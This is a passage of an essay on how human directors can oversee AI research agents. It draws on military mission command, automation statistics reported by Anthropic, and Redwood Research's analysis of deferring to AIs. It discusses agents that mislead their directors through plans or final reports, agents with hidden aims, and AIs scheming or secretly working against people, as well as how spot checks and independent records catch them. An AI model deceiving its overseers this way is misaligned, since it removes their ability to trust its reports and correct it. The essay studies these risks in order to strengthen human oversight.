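The backbrief can't cover choices that come up later. If an agent meets one choice its plan didn't foresee in every four hours of work, and gets nine out of ten of them right, a four-hour job has a 90% chance of finishing without a wrong choice and a forty-hour job has a 35% chance. The backbrief also won't show whether the agent forgets an instruction on the second day or passes a garbled version of the task to the agents it starts. For long jobs, the director would do better to move a few of the six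 slots from the start of the work to the middle.

A backbrief doesn't protect the director from an agent that misleads, because everything in it comes from the agent. An agent with a hidden aim can describe an excellent plan, and so can one that has merely learned what directors like to hear. The agent's final report has the same weakness. To catch a misleading report, the director needs evidence that the agent didn't write and can't edit, such as computing account records, network logs, or someone else's rerun of the experiment.

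Checks of this kind can work even when they are rare. Suppose that 5% of finished jobs come with a misleading report, and that each day the director picks one finished job at random and compares its report with the records. Over twenty working days, the director has a 64% chance of catching at least one misleading report, assuming the comparison always exposes the problem. Nobody can read 41 hours of records in ten minutes, so at the higher ratio another AI system would have to do most of the reading, and the director would need a way of checking that system too.

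## Setting the purpose when the agents know more than the director

Backbriefs, monitors and spot checks all compare an agent's work with a purpose, so their value depends on how good the purpose is. In mission command, the superior sets the purpose because he normally sees more of the whole operation, while the subordinate sees more of his immediate situation.

An AI research agent may come to know both the details of its own experiments and the field's literature better than the director does, and it may see sooner which questions are worth asking.

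### What the director still has

Part of a director's larger view is information that nobody has told the agents. The company may be about to drop a product, or another team may already be running the same experiment. An agent can take in such a fact in seconds, so the director's advantage lasts only until someone mentions it. A director who withheld such facts to keep that advantage would get worse research.

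Knowing more than the director doesn't give an agent the authority to set the purpose. Somebody still has to decide what the company wants and how much risk to take for it, and then answer for the result. An agent may learn that the team must decide on preference training by 30 June, and may know the options, but the choice still belongs to the team. In an army, the same officer usually has both the wider knowledge and the authority, so the doctrine has seldom needed to separate them.

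Directing is harder for people who know less about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A Claude model rated how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success (success with evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert.

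Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a director may need only a working grasp of the field. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The user's expertise and the session's success were judged from the same transcripts, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert. Many of these users also knew things about their own work that the agent didn't, so the study can't show how well people do when they know less than the agent about everything.

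### What counts as finished in research

A commander can see that an operation has succeeded when the bridge is captured, but researchers often find out along the way that they were looking for the wrong thing. In 1964 two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, wanted a quiet antenna so that they could measure radio waves from the Milky Way. They couldn't get rid of a faint hiss, even after removing the pigeons that nested in the antenna. Physicists at Princeton recognised the hiss as radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson later won a Nobel Prize for finding it, although they had failed to reach their original end state of a quiet antenna.

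No director could have written that discovery into an end state, but an intent can include a question, the evidence that would settle it, and how the answer will be used. The intent for the truthfulness project already did this. The question was whether preference training makes the model less truthful, and the team would use the answer to make its decision about the next model.

Suppose the agent finds that the model answers truthfully when asked directly but gives in when a user insists on a mistake. The original question no longer has a single answer. The team's intended use of the answer still helps the agent choose what to do next, because the team needs to know how often users insist and whether a change to the training would prevent the problem. If the team had wanted to publish a paper on how models store facts, the same finding would call for quite different experiments.

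The standard of evidence has to be set before the results come in. Suppose an agent tries ten unrelated measures of truthfulness and then picks which one to use. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. People fool themselves this way too, but an agent can try ten measures in an afternoon. An agent should be free to propose a better question at any time, but it should ask the director before changing the standard and say which results it has already seen.

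Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, describes a project that came close to this form. People gave a group of agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They scored answers by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

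The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If the people who set the task wanted a way to supervise models of that size, their question was good but their standard was too narrow, because the scoring rule left out the most important test for that purpose, which was whether the result held at that scale.

### Writing an intent and approving one

Agents that know the field might have suggested that missing test. A user can ask a coding agent to draft the goal it will then pursue, and OpenAI's Codex can start a goal itself. The director then only has to approve the goal.

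Staffs in armies and navies have long written intents for their commanders. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Bill Shafley, a captain who commanded an American destroyer squadron, objects that the planning process leaves the drafting to staffs, who have neither the authority to carry out operations nor accountability for them. Staffs structure the drafts around the data they have collected, and the drafts consist of tasks, end states and levels of acceptable risk. His own staff worked hard on its orders and refined the format each time, but after every order he still ended up explaining to the other commanders, in plain language, what it was about.

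Shafley's model is the five-sentence letter that Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his carrier commanders before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Shafley paraphrases it as telling them to avoid attack unless they knew they could win. Nimitz was less strict, telling them not to expose their ships to a stronger force without a good prospect of doing it more damage than they suffered. An admiral who waited to be sure of winning might never have attacked at Midway, where the Japanese had four carriers and the Americans three. Shafley admires the letter and spent decades at sea, yet his restatement changed its intent. A director should expect that a helpful agent could do the same.

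Shafley relies only on his own experience, and he doesn't compare how subordinates performed under the two kinds of statement. He also admits why commanders leave the writing to others. Briefings and night-time phone calls took up the time he needed for thinking during exercises.

Suppose two research directors must each decide what their agents will study next quarter. Marta spends a morning writing half a page. Joel asks his agents for a proposal. They read several hundred papers and past project records, consider twenty questions, and send him three with a recommendation. Their draft is clearer than Marta's page, and he signs it after ten minutes.

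If the head of the company asks why the team is studying truthfulness, Joel can repeat the reasons in the draft, which are good ones. Marta can also explain what she gave up for it, such as a study of how the model handles medical questions. Joel has never heard of the seventeen questions his agents left out.

Both can refuse a proposal. But Joel has a veto over only three options, and to reject all three he would need some idea of what a better one looks like. The agents can also produce more evidence for their recommendation than he can gather against it.

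Halfway through the quarter, an experiment indicates that the model becomes less truthful, but only in long conversations. Marta chose the topic because customers rely on the model for quick answers, so she can narrow the project or end it that day. Joel has to ask the agents what the finding means for the project, and their answer will probably become the new purpose.

Marta may still run the worse project. She could easily pick a question that the field settled two years ago, a mistake Joel's agents would have noticed. She can get most of the agents' help by writing her half page before she sees any proposal, then spending a second morning asking them to criticize it and name the best question she missed, and rewriting it herself.

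Joel could ask for all twenty questions, with a line on each, and ask a colleague for a rival proposal. Ministers can be in charge even when they sign papers that other people drafted, largely because opponents, journalists and other departments tell them what the papers left out. Joel could also check whether he is ready to sign by putting the draft away and trying to tell someone what result would make him abandon the project.

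### What Anthropic's automation index counts

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

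Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself noted the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A rater might, for example, give too much credit to a confident progress report. A steady bias of that kind would affect both months, so the rise is better supported than the level.

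"Leads" is a misleading word for AL4, because somebody else has written the purpose. Like the captain at the river, the agent gets a high-level prompt and chooses how to carry it out. Only at AL5 would the AI also identify the problem. The 26% is therefore roughly the share of work that Anthropic runs by something like mission command.

The index would also give Marta's and Joel's projects the same rating, because both type a high-level prompt and supervise, even though Joel's agents wrote his prompt. The study of Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring who sets direction. Its classifier attributed to users about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions, so Claude was already making about 30% of the planning decisions. The sessions ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and came from the general public,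 not Anthropic's researchers. A laboratory could get a better figure by counting how many of its projects began as an agent's suggestion, and how many such suggestions people turned down.

Anthropic means to publish the index regularly, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure in mid-October. Newer evidence comes from METR's eleven-week study of the company's research, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI. People remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

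Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that, as he understood it, METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

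People at Anthropic have a strong incentive to work like Joel. The company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without that wait, the same sessions could in principle hold up to five times as much work. The easiest way to keep an agent busy is to approve whatever it suggests doing next.

### Flexive command

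Some military writers would accept much of this, because they think decisions belong with whoever understands them best. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, reject the assumption that the officer on the spot normally sees more than headquarters. Hill was a professor at the US Army War College and Niemi an army colonel. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and networks are making awareness easier to get, even far from the battle, but understanding remains rare.

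One proposal, *flexive command*, is for an army to find the person who best understands a decision and get the decision to that person in time. That person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer a long way off. When the Apollo 13 astronauts needed an improvised air filter, engineers on the ground had to work out how to make it. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier thought of fitting plates to the noses of tanks to break through hedgerows. His commander let him try, and the idea soon became standard. On this view, mission command is one of several ways to run an operation, and the choice depends on how fast decisions come, how complex the problems are, how hard it is to communicate, and what failure would mean politically and strategically.

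In research, most decisions can wait a day, communication is easy, and the problems are complex. These conditions don't require a decision to be made in any particular place, so by Hill and Niemi's rule it should go to whoever understands it best. If that is an AI agent, the director hands over the choice of statistical test, then of experiments, then of questions, and eventually of the programme's purpose. Each step looks as reasonable as the one before, so a director could give up control of the purpose without ever deciding to.

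Hill and Niemi's own argument doesn't go that far. They judge command by how well operations support a war's political objectives, which a government sets. Their rule assigns decisions about how to reach an aim the army already has.

Hill and Niemi's fourth question raises another obstacle to handing everything over to the agents. They think senior leaders tend to take over decisions that risk disaster, as in the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when a local mistake might have started a nuclear war. If senior leaders should make such decisions because they understand the stakes best, an AI that understood the stakes better should take over from them. But if they should decide because they answer to the country for the result, the AI's better understanding wouldn't be a reason to replace them. Hill and Niemi didn't need to choose between these reasons, because a president in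 1962 had both the wider view and the responsibility.

Someone also has to judge who understands best, and a director who knows less than the agents is poorly placed to do it. Anthropic has tried to measure part of this, using 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. Several models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

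Anthropic says it deliberately chose moments when people had done badly. If researchers got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the model would do better on 64 of those but worse on 135 (15%) of the other 900, letting it make all 1,000 would be a mistake. The test can track improvement between models, but it doesn't measure how the model does on those 900, so it can't settle whether people should let the model decide.

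### Deferring to AI systems

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would happen if people deferred to AIs, meaning that AIs would do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors, manage outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. Redwood Research expects the pressure to defer to grow, because companies that insist on human decisions will fall behind. It also expects that people will eventually be unable to contain very capable systems that turn out to be hostile.

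People might defer to AIs only partly, trusting them with research but keeping strategy for themselves until later systems are good enough at it. For full deference, Redwood Research would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, roughly that of the best human experts, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be secretly working against people. Those systems would then help make their successors more trustworthy. Harms similarly expects a mostly corrigible AI to let people fix its remaining flaws.

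Redwood Research calls deferring to AIs in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time. It still guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers with perhaps a month's lead over rivals, though it puts a question mark beside the number. The guess doesn't account for the chance of getting a good start, which may be the harder part. Most of the analysis also assumes that other work has already dealt with AIs that scheme against people.

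Even under full deference, the AIs would remain corrigible to some group of people or to an institution that people run. Humans would also make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. So under this plan, knowing more wouldn't give the AIs the right to choose the goals.

Expertise helps people see what each choice would lead to, but it doesn't entitle the expert to choose for them. A patient who knows no surgery can refuse an operation, because it is her knee and she will have to live with the result. Elected ministers give orders to generals who know far more about war than they do.

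The comparison with a surgical patient is imperfect because the patient can tell afterwards whether her knee still hurts, while a director who can't follow the research may not recognise a bad result even when the work is finished. Learning what is possible also changes what people want, so if the agents do all the explaining, they will influence the director's aims without having any authority to set them.

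It also matters how broadly directors define the ends they keep for themselves. Under Redwood Research's plan, the AIs would decide when to build more capable systems and how much safety work to do first. Someone thinking about how to govern the Earth would see these decisions as means, but for the director of a research programme they are most of the purpose. A director who keeps only the broadest aims can hardly detect when the agents diverge from them, because almost any research plan is compatible with a well-governed planet. Directors need to keep decisions that are specific enough for them to notice a departure, such as what the results are for, who may use them, and which risks are too great.

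Some of these decisions need little technical knowledge. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and says computing power is an imperfect measure of effort. A person who couldn't design any of the experiments could still decide that the share should be 20%. That person would need to know roughly what the extra 14 percentage points would make possible and what other work would have to stop, and should get at least one estimate from someone other than the agents doing the work.
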